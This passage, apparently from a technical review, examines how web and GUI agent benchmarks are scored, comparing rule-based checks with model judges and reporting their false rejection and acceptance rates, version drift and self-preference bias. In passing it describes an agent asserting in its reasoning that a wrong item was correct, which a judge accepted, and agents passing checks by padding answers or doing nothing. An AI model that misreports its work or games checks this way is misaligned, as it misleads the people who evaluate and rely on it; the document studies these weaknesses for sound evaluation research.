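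Models also tend to add requirements that the user never stated, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it earned 5 of 6, or 0.83, and passed. The remedy is to instruct the model to include only what the task requires, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. A person could also read the rubric before any agent attempts the task, as with a property test.

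A rubric can also penalise the same mistake twice. One task was to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. Suppose the list is worth 3 points, the choice of name 3 and the net worth 4. If the agent loses the points for both the name and the net worth, it scores 3/10. The Universal Verifier judges each criterion by what the agent believed at that point, so the agent would lose only the points for the name and score 7/10.

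The process score is a fairer measure of how well the agent worked, but it can't replace judging the result, because the user still gets the wrong person's net worth.

### Process and outcome

The two scores are meant to differ when something outside the agent's control prevents success. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from ordering, it can get full marks for process and fail on outcome. A developer can then see that the agent needs a password rather than better training.

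The choice of score can change a benchmark's results considerably. When Rosset and colleagues applied the Universal Verifier to 597 runs by GPT-5 on WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, 63.5 percent succeeded by process and 39.9 percent by outcome. Outside obstacles may not explain the whole gap, because an agent can also reach a process score of 0.8 while missing something essential. Suppose a rubric for the Joplin task gives two points for the circle, two for the rectangle and one for each corner on the circle. A drawing with one corner off the circle earns 7 of 8 points, or 0.88, but fails the task. A benchmark that reports how many tasks its agents completed should use the outcome.

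### What a reasonable user would accept

The model judges the outcome by whether a reasonable user would regard the task as done. This allows many correct results but requires assumptions about what users want. Rosset and colleagues assume users care mostly about their main purpose and forgive small deviations, such as rounding $5.95 to $6 or booking a table through a different site. They assume users would not forgive an invented fact or an unrequested warranty. But a user with loyalty points may care a great deal which site the agent uses.

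The face-wash rubric also makes an assumption about permission. The user asks the agent to buy the product, but the rubric requires it to proceed only until it would need the user's approval. This is sensible for a benchmark on a live shopping site, but some users would expect the agent to complete the purchase.

In practice, a set of rules defines what a reasonable user would accept. Rosset and colleagues noticed that early versions failed many runs over trivial points, so they added a rule to separate these from critical failures. A later revision, written by an AI agent, listed details that should never cause a failure, such as approximate walking times. Rules like these make verdicts more predictable, but they may pass results that don't meet a particular user's needs, such as an approximate walking time for someone who has to catch a train.

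Careful reviewers also disagree about what counts as success. AgentRewardBench is a collection of labelled web runs. An expert on the team reviewed 30 runs that its annotators had marked as successes and rejected eight. In one of these, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. The team's in-house annotators labelled the runs used to develop the verifier according to the verifier's own guidelines. Their agreement with the verifier is therefore good evidence that it follows those guidelines, but weaker evidence that other users would share the preferences behind them.

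### Success that was there from the start

A correct final state doesn't prove that the agent did anything. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Video2World, in which an agent watches a video of a task, builds a simulated copy of the scene and programs a robot to repeat the task there. An early scoring rule checked only whether objects ended up in the right place. In one scene, the lampshade that the robot had to put in place already counted as correctly placed at the start, so all three sets of robot actions that the researchers tried got full marks.

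Tang and colleagues now require an object that starts in the right place to leave it and then return. With this change, all three lampshade runs failed, and the verdicts on the other 33 runs in the test did not change. Most benchmarks can prevent the problem during set-up, as AndroidWorld does by emptying the message database before each texting task. In Video2World the agent builds the starting scene, so the designers can't rule out a scene in which the task is already done.

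Another of their revisions loosened a rule that had wrongly rejected two runs. In both, the robot left a bottle standing upright on the table, as the task required, but the rule had the two ends of the bottle reversed and required a final position close to the one in the video. The new rule accepts any position on the supporting surface if the robot turned the bottle upright, released it and left it at rest. A program applies all these rules, so checking more than the final state doesn't always require a model judge.

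Checking the route can also cause false rejections. *Inhabitant* (2026), which tests agents that control a simulated person, had two tasks in which the agent must take fruit out of a fridge, put it on a table and close the door. The original rule, written by people, required all the fruit to be on the table before the door closed. This was in effect a phantom criterion, because an agent that closed the door while holding the last piece, and then put it down, had also followed the instruction. The researchers replaced the rule with a check of the final state.

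A check that covers the whole run also has to specify whether success must last until the end. *WorldFailBench* (2026) instructs judges of robot videos to accept a run once the task is visibly complete, even if the state changes afterwards. Under the same rule, an agent would pass the surfer task if it paused the video at the right moment and then resumed it. If the user wants the video to stay paused, the rubric should require it to be paused at the end of the run.

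### Judges that inspect the workspace

Screenshots from the run show only what the agent looked at. Some evaluators therefore open the files and applications after the agent has finished. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes one that first reads the saved record and then examines the agent's computer through the command line, the browser and the screen. If the task is to export a spreadsheet as a PDF, the record may show only that the agent gave the export command. The evaluator checks that the file exists, opens it and compares its contents with the spreadsheet. It can also report that a question is unresolved.

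For the drawing task, an evaluator like this could zoom in on each corner of the rectangle. For the video, it could take two screenshots a few seconds apart to see whether the picture moves. But inspection can change the result, since a tap meant to reveal the player's controls might also resume playback. The NorthCUA team therefore saves the final state first and logs the evaluator's actions separately. The team uses this evaluator to help select training examples. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from scores on its own attempts, the team uses test programs to compute those scores.

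Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, measured the benefit of inspection indirectly. In their system, an agent makes six attempts at a task over three rounds. An evaluator inspects the results, and its findings help to improve the agent's instructions and to select the final output. In one comparison, the evaluator could read the existing records but not inspect anything itself. The official scores for the selected outputs, averaged over three repetitions, were:

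| Tasks | With inspection | Without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, 600 office workflows (passed) | 37.0% | 34.3% |
| τ³ Banking, 97 customer-service tasks (passed) | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| GDPval, 133 professional documents (average rubric score) | 82.4% | 80.5% |

Inspection helped on all three, but the gains were modest, and the gain on GDPval was no larger than the typical variation between repetitions. The figures also only measure how well the agent did with the evaluator's help. A more accurate evaluator would produce such gains, but the gains don't show how many of its verdicts were correct.

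Lin and colleagues also tested selection alone by having evaluators choose from the same six outputs for each AutomationBench task. An evaluator that had revised its inspection procedures chose a passing output 4.6 percentage points more often than the original version, so knowing what to inspect matters too. In a budget spreadsheet, for instance, the early checks read only labels and headings, while a revised version retrieved the expense and revenue figures. An evaluator can still misread what it finds. In one finance task, it treated a file's timestamp as a business date and selected a failed output.

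### What the extra steps cost

A judge that looks only at the final screenshot needs one request to a model. For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the Universal Verifier needed 65 requests: three to write the rubric and score the text, 47 to rate the screenshots, ten to extract evidence and five for the remaining steps. Many of these can run at the same time, and a smaller model can rate the screenshots. WebJudge would need about 49 requests for the same run. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to select the screenshots, which leaves only two requests to a large model.

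The Universal Verifier also consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions, which an expert developed over three weeks. This is harder to review than Judge 6's short prompt, and a mistake in the rubric affects every later step. Rosset and colleagues report that older judges improved only modestly when given the same newer model, which suggests that the added structure is useful. But their verifier rejected nearly a third of the successes, though it accepted very few failures.

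Long rubrics also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports that its evaluator agreed with people on 96.86 percent of 732 rubric items across 60 submissions. With about 12 items each, the evaluator would get every item right for only about two-thirds of the submissions if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult submissions, which would make the true share higher. If success requires passing every item, a single wrong rejection fails a correct submission.

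Judging the whole run is more worthwhile when more of the relevant evidence is missing from the final state. A purchase can go wrong at many points that the confirmation page doesn't show. The finished Joplin drawing contains most of the relevant evidence, and more screenshots wouldn't help a model judge whether a corner touches the circle. A program that measures the corners and compares the other notes before and after the run would need less computation, and the action log could show the order of the shapes.

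## Which checks misjudge more often, measured against people

On web tasks, rule-based checks (the test programs and answer-matching rules that come with a benchmark) tend to err by rejecting good work. Model judges more often err by accepting bad work, although recent ones are stricter and now reject a lot of good work too. Nearly all the evidence comes from websites, and the human reviewers used as the standard disagree with each other on 10 to 20 percent of runs.

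### What reviewers recovered from rejected runs

The October 2026 study *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, by a team from the company Techtouch and the Institute of Science Tokyo, tested GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The team used four set-ups, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written hints about the procedure. WebArena's own checks judged every run, and people then reviewed each run the checks had rejected.

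The reviewers changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. Typical reasons were an equivalent answer in another format, harmless extra text, or a change to the site that the check had missed. They didn't give credit for near misses. In one sales report task, the agent entered the right dates but never ran the report, so the verdict remained a failure.

| Set-up | Accepted by the checks | Successes after review | Share of successes missed |
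|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with hints | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with hints | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

The review raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Across the four set-ups, the 47 corrected verdicts make up 10 percent of the checks' rejections, close to the 10.7 percent that Dong and colleagues found in other benchmarks. But they make up 20 percent of all successes, which is the better estimate of the false rejection rate.

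The errors also distorted comparisons between set-ups. Without hints, the agent appeared to complete six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps, but after the review the difference was one. At 15 steps, the hints appeared to make no difference, but after the review the agent had three more successes with them.

The team reviewed only rejected runs, so it couldn't find false acceptances. If some accepted runs were really failures, the true number of successes is lower than the table shows, and the checks wrongly rejected a larger share of them. The reviewers also knew that the checks had rejected every run they looked at, and the paper doesn't report how often two reviewers agreed.

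WebArena's checks do accept some failures, according to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025). In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they estimate that the benchmark overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. Some of its rules only check that the right answer appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent can pass by including a lot of irrelevant text.

One of their examples is a mistake by the model judge that WebArena uses for some written answers. The question was how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted this. A program that looked for the number 63 would have rejected that answer, but it would also have rejected a correct answer that gave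 the two times without adding them.

The false acceptance rate of a rule-based check can depend heavily on how the agent behaves. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so an unchanged database counts as success. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to look for such faults. In the Joplin task, it would leave a blank canvas, which any usable check must reject.

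### Rules and model judges on the same runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested rules and model judges on the same runs, including both accepted and rejected ones. The dataset contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six researchers with experience of web agents labelled the runs, using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. For one agent's WebArena runs, a second person also labelled each run and agreed with the first on 89.3 percent of them.

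The paper reports each check's precision, the share of accepted runs that were real successes, and its recall, the share of real successes that it accepted. The false rejection rate is 1 minus the recall. The false acceptance rate also depends on s, the share of all runs that succeeded:

false acceptance rate = s / (1 − s) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Rosset and colleagues count 356 successes among the 1,302 runs, so s is about 0.27. Assuming that this share also holds for the runs used to test the checks, the rates are:

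| Check | Precision | False rejection | False acceptance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 44.1% | 4% |
| New judge with GPT-4o | 69.8% | 16.9% | 14% |
| New judge with Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 10.2% | 19% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge with GPT-4o | 67.6% | 28.5% | 13% |
| NNetNav's judge with Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 17.6% | 28% |

Lù and colleagues designed the new judge, and the version used here reads a text description of the final page. NNetNav is a method for training web agents that includes a judge. None of the 12 judges in the study had a precision above 70 percent.

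The rules rejected good answers for trivial reasons. One question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". When the judges made mistakes, they had often missed a condition of the task. In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The judge accepted the run even though the agent found the cereal but never bought it.

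The judges also relied heavily on the agent's own account. In one run, the agent was supposed to open the item in the second row and second column but opened one in the first row. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this was the right item, and the judge accepted the claim. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Lù and colleagues removed the final screenshot, leaving the judge with no view of the page. Precision fell only from 64.5 to 60.7 percent, and recall from 78.3 to 73.9 percent, so the judge evidently got most of the information it used from the agent's actions and reasoning.

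Both kinds of error affected the agents' scores on WebArena:

| Agent | People | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules and the judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but people scored GPT-4o 9 percentage points higher. The percentages imply 78 tasks per agent, so Qwen2.5-VL led by only three tasks under the rules and two under the judge. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the errors. It also didn't favour the agent built on the same model as the judge.

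These results depend on the labels, which may have been too generous. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 runs that the study had labelled as successes. If the same share of all labelled successes were really failures, and the rules had rejected every one, the rules' false rejection rate would be about 24 percent instead of 44. That assumption is extreme, but the resulting rate would be close to what the WebArena-Lite audit found. The models are also old, and newer judges behave differently.

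### Lenient judges and strict ones

Rosset and colleagues published CUAVerifierBench, a collection of labelled runs for testing judges. It contains 140 runs on WebTailBench and 106 on Online-Mind2Web, all by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. They compared WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge with the outcome verdicts of their own Universal Verifier. The error rates were:

| Judge | Model | WebTailBench: false rejection | WebTailBench: false acceptance | Online-Mind2Web: false rejection | Online-Mind2Web: false acceptance |
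|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 12% | 60% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 33% | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 57% | 7% | 29% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% | 31% | 8% |

A stronger model made the older judges stricter but not better in every respect. On the WebTailBench runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut false acceptance from 45 to 10 percent but raised false rejection from 24 to 44 percent. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, rose only from 0.31 to 0.43, still below the Universal Verifier's 0.64.

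Rosset and colleagues' further tests on the WebTailBench runs only partly support their conclusion that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its structure and not from the model. With GPT-4o, the verifier had a false rejection rate of 12 percent and a false acceptance rate of 36 percent, both lower than for WebVoyager's judge with the same model, so the structure helps. But changing the model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut false acceptance by 35 points in either judge, while switching from WebVoyager's judge to the Universal Verifier cut it by only 9. The structure made more difference to false rejection, which was 12 points lower with either model.

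The strictest judge doesn't necessarily give the most accurate success rate. If s is the true success rate, the measured rate is

measured rate = s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × false acceptance rate

The published rates imply that about 81 of the 140 WebTailBench runs succeeded, or 58 percent. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, the more lenient of the two, would pass about 63 percent of the runs, and the Universal Verifier about 40 percent. WebVoyager's judge therefore comes closer to the true rate, although many of its verdicts are wrong. On Online-Mind2Web, only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, or 16 percent. WebVoyager's judge would pass about 64 percent of those runs, and the Universal Verifier about 18 percent. When most runs fail, even a moderate false acceptance rate can greatly inflate the score.

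A judge's accuracy also varies from one test to another. The WebVoyager judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.70 in its original test, but with GPT-4o it was 0.31 on the WebTailBench runs and 0.13 on the Online-Mind2Web runs. The agent, the tasks and the people's standards had all changed, so the original figure alone isn't enough evidence that the judge is reliable on another benchmark.

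The 1 percent false acceptance rate also calls for caution, because Rosset and colleagues used those 140 runs to develop the verifier, and it may do worse on other tasks. Only about 59 of the runs were failures, and even a judge that made no mistakes on 59 failures could have an underlying false acceptance rate of up to about 5 percent. The false rejection rate on the Online-Mind2Web runs is even less certain, because only about 17 of them were successes and one run changes the rate by 6 points.

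### People changed their verdicts after reading the verifier's

Two outside annotators judged each Online-Mind2Web run in two stages. First they saw the task, the unscored rubric and the run. Then they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. Rosset and colleagues report that the annotators changed 16.6 percent of their individual verdicts. Of the 34 changes, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier, and one went against it.

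The error rates depend heavily on which set of labels counts as correct:

| People's labels | False rejection | False acceptance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verifier's output | 62% | 5% | 0.39 |
| After seeing it | 35% | 4% | 0.63 |

The main comparison of judges on the Online-Mind2Web runs uses the later labels. This probably favours the Universal Verifier over the other two judges, because its arguments had helped change the labels. When people relabelled a run as a failure, it became a false acceptance for any judge that had accepted it.

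Some of the changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. One annotator at first gave it credit for setting the right filters, but the verifier's output then identified a cheaper car visible in the results. In another task, the agent listed plausible services for several UPS locations, but no screenshot showed them. The annotator had accepted them based on general knowledge, then changed the verdict.

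People may also have deferred to a detailed argument, even when their first verdict was reasonable. The design can't distinguish this from annotators correcting real mistakes, because every annotator saw the verifier's actual output. A better test would show some annotators an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict and measure how many changed their minds.

Before they saw the verifier's output, the two annotators agreed on the outcome in 79.6 percent of runs, with a kappa of 0.57. After seeing it, they agreed on 82.5 percent, but kappa fell slightly to 0.53. They labelled fewer runs as successes the second time, so more of the agreement could be due to chance.

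On independent labels of the outcome, Rosset and colleagues' verifier agreed with people much less (kappa 0.39) than people agreed with each other (0.57). Their conclusion that the two levels of agreement are about the same holds only for the later labels. The annotators agreed less about how well the agent had worked (0.45) than about the outcome, so their ratings of the agent's work are a weaker basis for testing a judge.

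### Twelve ratings for each drawing

People disagree much more when judging how good a drawing is. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) gave agents built on 14 models a canvas with a starting shape and asked them to turn it into the most original drawing they could. Each agent did this five times for each of 30 shapes, and the agents made 2,100 drawings in all. Twelve people rated every drawing from 1 to 5 for creativity and for how recognisable it was, without being told that machines had made the drawings.

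Agreement among individual raters was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.25 for creativity and 0.40 for recognisability. The average of many ratings is more dependable because individual differences partly cancel. If one rating has a reliability of ρ, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.25 and k = 12, this gives 3 / 3.75 = 0.80, the reliability the researchers report for their averages. Three raters would reach only 0.50. A benchmark that relies on one person's judgment of whether a drawing is "original" therefore has a poor standard for testing its judge, however careful that person is.

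Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender also tested AuDrA, an automated scorer that other researchers had trained on human drawings. On new human drawings of the same kind, its scores correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings. But on the agents' drawings, its scores mostly tracked the amount of ink. They correlated with ink at 0.86, compared with 0.69 on human drawings. People's creativity ratings of the agents' drawings correlated with ink at only 0.40.

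The difference affected the ranking. AuDrA gave its highest average score to Claude Opus 5, which used more than three times as much ink as the average person and often filled the background with texture. People ranked Claude Opus 5 eighth of the 14 models and GPT-6 Astra first.

The researchers then built their own scorer and fitted it to people's ratings of agents' drawings. They tested it on each model in turn, leaving that model's drawings out of the fitting. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 and ranked the models almost exactly as people did, though it still favoured ink somewhat. A designer who tests a check only on human drawings, which are easy to collect, may not notice how it misjudges an agent's work.

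### From websites to videos and drawings

A property test for the Joplin task won't necessarily have WebArena's high false rejection rate. Many of WebArena's errors come from the wording of an answer, whereas the Joplin test would check coordinates. It could still reject a correct result if its tolerance is too tight or if it fails to find a shaky circle. Tests that read an application's state can also be much more accurate than WebArena's, as OpenComputer's repaired programs were.

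The closest evidence on model judges in AgentRewardBench comes from VisualWebArena, where the tasks depend on pictures. The judges' precision there was 54.5 to 64.8 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for rule-based checks. But those tasks involve recognising things such as products in photographs, which is different from deciding whether a line touches a circle or a surfer is fully upright.

VenusBench-Mobile's drawing judge avoids one of the main causes of judging errors on websites, because it never sees the agent's own account of what it did. In the first published results, it accepted only 4 of 81 drawing and editing runs, so it wrongly accepted at most 5 percent of the failed runs. That rate may be low because the agents' failures were obvious, and better agents will produce failures that are harder to tell from successes. The scores don't give a similar limit on how often the judge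 rejected correct results.

People would probably agree more on these tasks than on creativity, but annotators would still need a written rule for borderline cases before they start.

### A direct comparison of all four checks

AgentRewardBench comes closest to a direct comparison, since it tests rules and several model judges on the same labelled runs. But it doesn't include a comparison with a reference image or a judge that uses a rubric. CUAVerifierBench includes a rubric but no rule-based check, and PainterBench has no pass-or-fail verdicts. A study that settled the question for video and drawing could work as follows:

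1. **Collect the results.** For each of the two tasks, the researchers gather 200 correct and 200 incorrect final states from several agents. They save the screenshot, the whole run, and the shape coordinates or player position. If a check's true error rate is 10 percent, 200 cases are enough to measure it to within about 4 points.
2. **Label them.** Three people judge each state by a written rule, without seeing any check's verdict. At half a minute per judgment, the 800 states would take 20 hours of work in total.
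3. **Fix the checks in advance.** The researchers set the reference image, the tolerances, the prompts and the rubric using a separate sample. Both model-based checks use the same model, so that a difference between them comes from the evidence and the instructions.
4. **Report both error rates.** The results also list errors by type, such as a corner 10 pixels off the circle, a pause half a second early, or a video that is still playing.

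The main difficulty would be finding enough correct drawings. At VenusBench-Mobile's original success rate of about 5 percent, collecting 200 would take around 4,000 runs. PainterBench's agents can draw circles and lines by giving coordinates, and they finished all but one of their 2,100 drawings, so researchers could get more correct drawings by setting the circle-and-rectangle task with the same tools. The extra successes wouldn't distort the error rates, because each rate covers only the correct or only the incorrect results.

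Because every check would judge the same final states, the researchers could focus on cases where two checks disagree. Suppose the property test and the screenshot judge disagreed on 40 of the 400 drawings, and people agreed with the property test on 30 of those. If the two checks were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 300 times.

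## Whether scores can be repeated and compared over time

Designers who favour test programs also object that model judges make scores harder to compare over time. People use benchmark scores mainly to compare an agent with other or earlier agents, and the comparison is fair only if all of them faced the same check. Anyone can rerun a published test program years later, but a model judge may give a different verdict when rerun on the same result, and the company that hosts the model can update or withdraw it.

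### The same runs under two judges

Rosset and colleagues scored the same runs with each benchmark's own model judge and with their Universal Verifier, using its outcome verdicts. The success rates were:

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
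| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-5 beats Fara-7B under both judges on all three benchmarks, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 leads by 16 points with the first judge and by 33 with the second. A reader who compared Fara-7B's score from the first judge with GPT-5's from the second would conclude that Fara-7B was the better agent.

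Published comparisons often mix checks in this way. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) tested an H Company agent on WebArena, but replaced the benchmark's string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected 71 of the 812 tasks. The agent scored 69.6 percent with the corrections and 67.4 percent without them, and even the lower score was higher than any earlier result. The corrections therefore added about 2 points. Both scores come from the model judges, so they don't show how much replacing string matching added. It could have added more than the corrections did, since human review of rejected runs added 5 to 8 points in the WebArena-Lite audit.

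Andreux and colleagues report that their agent scored 97.1 percent on WebVoyager, where the previous best was 93.9. The benchmark's original judge was a single GPT-4V model, but they used three votes from GPT-4o. They estimate that language-model judges are wrong 5 to 10 percent of the time, which is more than the agent's 3.2-point lead.

They also report that the agent completed each WebVoyager task at least once in ten attempts. Repeated attempts make false acceptances much more likely to affect the score. If a judge accepts 5 percent of failed runs and its errors are independent, an agent that fails a task ten times still has a 40 percent chance of being accepted at least once. If the judge accepts 45 percent of failed runs, the chance is over 99 percent.

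### Asking the same judge again

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Setting its temperature to zero makes it always choose the most likely next word, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items at temperature zero.

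A score changes less than the individual verdicts do, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 16 of 100 verdicts change and each is equally likely to go either way, the score typically moves by about √16 = 4 points. That is still enough to reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

More elaborate judges can vary more from one repetition to the next. Over three repetitions on the Online-Mind2Web runs, the Universal Verifier's false rejection rate had a standard deviation of 7 points, while the rate for WebVoyager's judge hardly changed. With identical prompts, the Universal Verifier's agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71. Rosset and colleagues attribute much of their verifier's variation to the rubric, which a model writes afresh each time. A benchmark could remove this source of variation by writing each rubric once and storing it.

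### New versions and new instructions

Even with a stored rubric, changing the model that applies it can change the score considerably. Rosset and colleagues had different models apply the same rubrics to the same 140 runs by Fara-7B. Their published error rates imply that GPT-5 would pass about 45 percent of the runs, GPT-5.1 55 percent, GPT-5.2 42 percent and GPT-5.4 44 percent. People passed about 58 percent. Switching from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would lower the agent's score by 13 points on the same runs, although kappa fell only from 0.74 to 0.68.

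A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote individual comments on each one.

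In the three pairs of open models, changing the version replaced 37 to 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent. Rescoring with the same version also replaced some proposals, but changing the version replaced more, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Rankings of agents should be more stable than rankings of single proposals, because an agent's score is an average over many tasks.

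A newer version of a judge model may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive MiniMax models on four sets of human-labelled answers and found no reliable difference in accuracy between one release and the next. The most accurate judge varied by dataset.

A change of instructions can have a similar effect. Revising the Universal Verifier's prompts to make the model overlook certain minor faults corrected more than ten false rejections. Ten more acceptances among 140 runs would raise an agent's score by 7 points. If a leaderboard's operator makes such a change without announcing it, users may mistake the higher score for progress. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a changed judge from a changed system, simulates a change of instructions with a prompt that tells the judge to choose the lower of two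 scores when in doubt.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may prefer its own model family's answers because they are better, which makes favouritism hard to measure. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoid this problem by comparing how different judges treat the same candidate. In head-to-head comparisons, answers from the Yi models received 49.7 percent support from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the other three judges. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

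Splitting the verdict into yes-or-no criteria doesn't remove judges' bias toward their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias changed scores by up to 10 points.

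Other studies found weaker bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own families, but that this had little effect on the comparison between models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

These studies all concern written answers. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict the wording of answers from their own model family, and accounting for this reduced their measured preference for those answers by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, but if it does, a judge that sees only a finished drawing should be less affected than one that also reads the agent's reasoning.

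### From the measured score to the true one

If researchers know a check's error rates, they can estimate how far its score is from the truth. Let p be the true success rate, FR the false rejection rate and FA the false acceptance rate. With q for the measured score, the formula used earlier to compare lenient and strict judges becomes

q = p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)FA

Suppose an agent succeeds on 5 percent of its tasks, roughly the measured rate for drawing and editing in VenusBench-Mobile's first results. With the Universal Verifier's error rates on the WebTailBench runs, FR = 32% and FA = 1%,

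q = 0.05 × 0.68 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0435

or about 4.4 percent. The score is nearly right, but 0.0095 of that 0.0435 comes from failed runs, so about a fifth of the accepted runs are failures. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o had FR = 24% and FA = 45% on the same runs. These rates give

q = 0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4655

or about 47 percent, and 92 percent of the accepted runs are failures.

Scores on hard tasks are the most distorted because false acceptances can outnumber the few real successes. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate p equals FA / (FA + FR), where FA and FR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The score is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it. The value is about 65 percent for WebVoyager's judge and 3 percent for the Universal Verifier.

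Judging errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. If a judge has the same error rates for two agents, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − FR − FA. A true improvement from 5 to 10 percent would appear as 1.6 points under WebVoyager's judge and 3.4 under the Universal Verifier. Apart from random variation, the agents would stay in the same order as long as FR and FA total less than 1.

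Solving the first equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges.

### When the correction is unreliable

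The formula needs error rates that apply to the runs in question. Fara-7B's two WebVoyager scores provide a test, since both come from the same runs and should give the same p. The table uses each judge's error rates from the two labelled sets of Fara-7B runs:

| Source of the error rates | p from the 74.6% score | p from the 37.9% score |
|---|---|---|
| WebTailBench runs | 95% | 55% |
| Online-Mind2Web runs | 52% | 49% |

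The error rates from WebTailBench clearly don't carry over to WebVoyager. The error rates from Online-Mind2Web give consistent answers, but this may be partly luck. If the false acceptance rate of WebVoyager's judge were 55 percent instead of 60, the estimate would be 59 percent instead of 52. The correction divides by 1 − FR − FA, which is only 0.28 for this judge, so a small mistake in the error rates causes a large one in the estimate.

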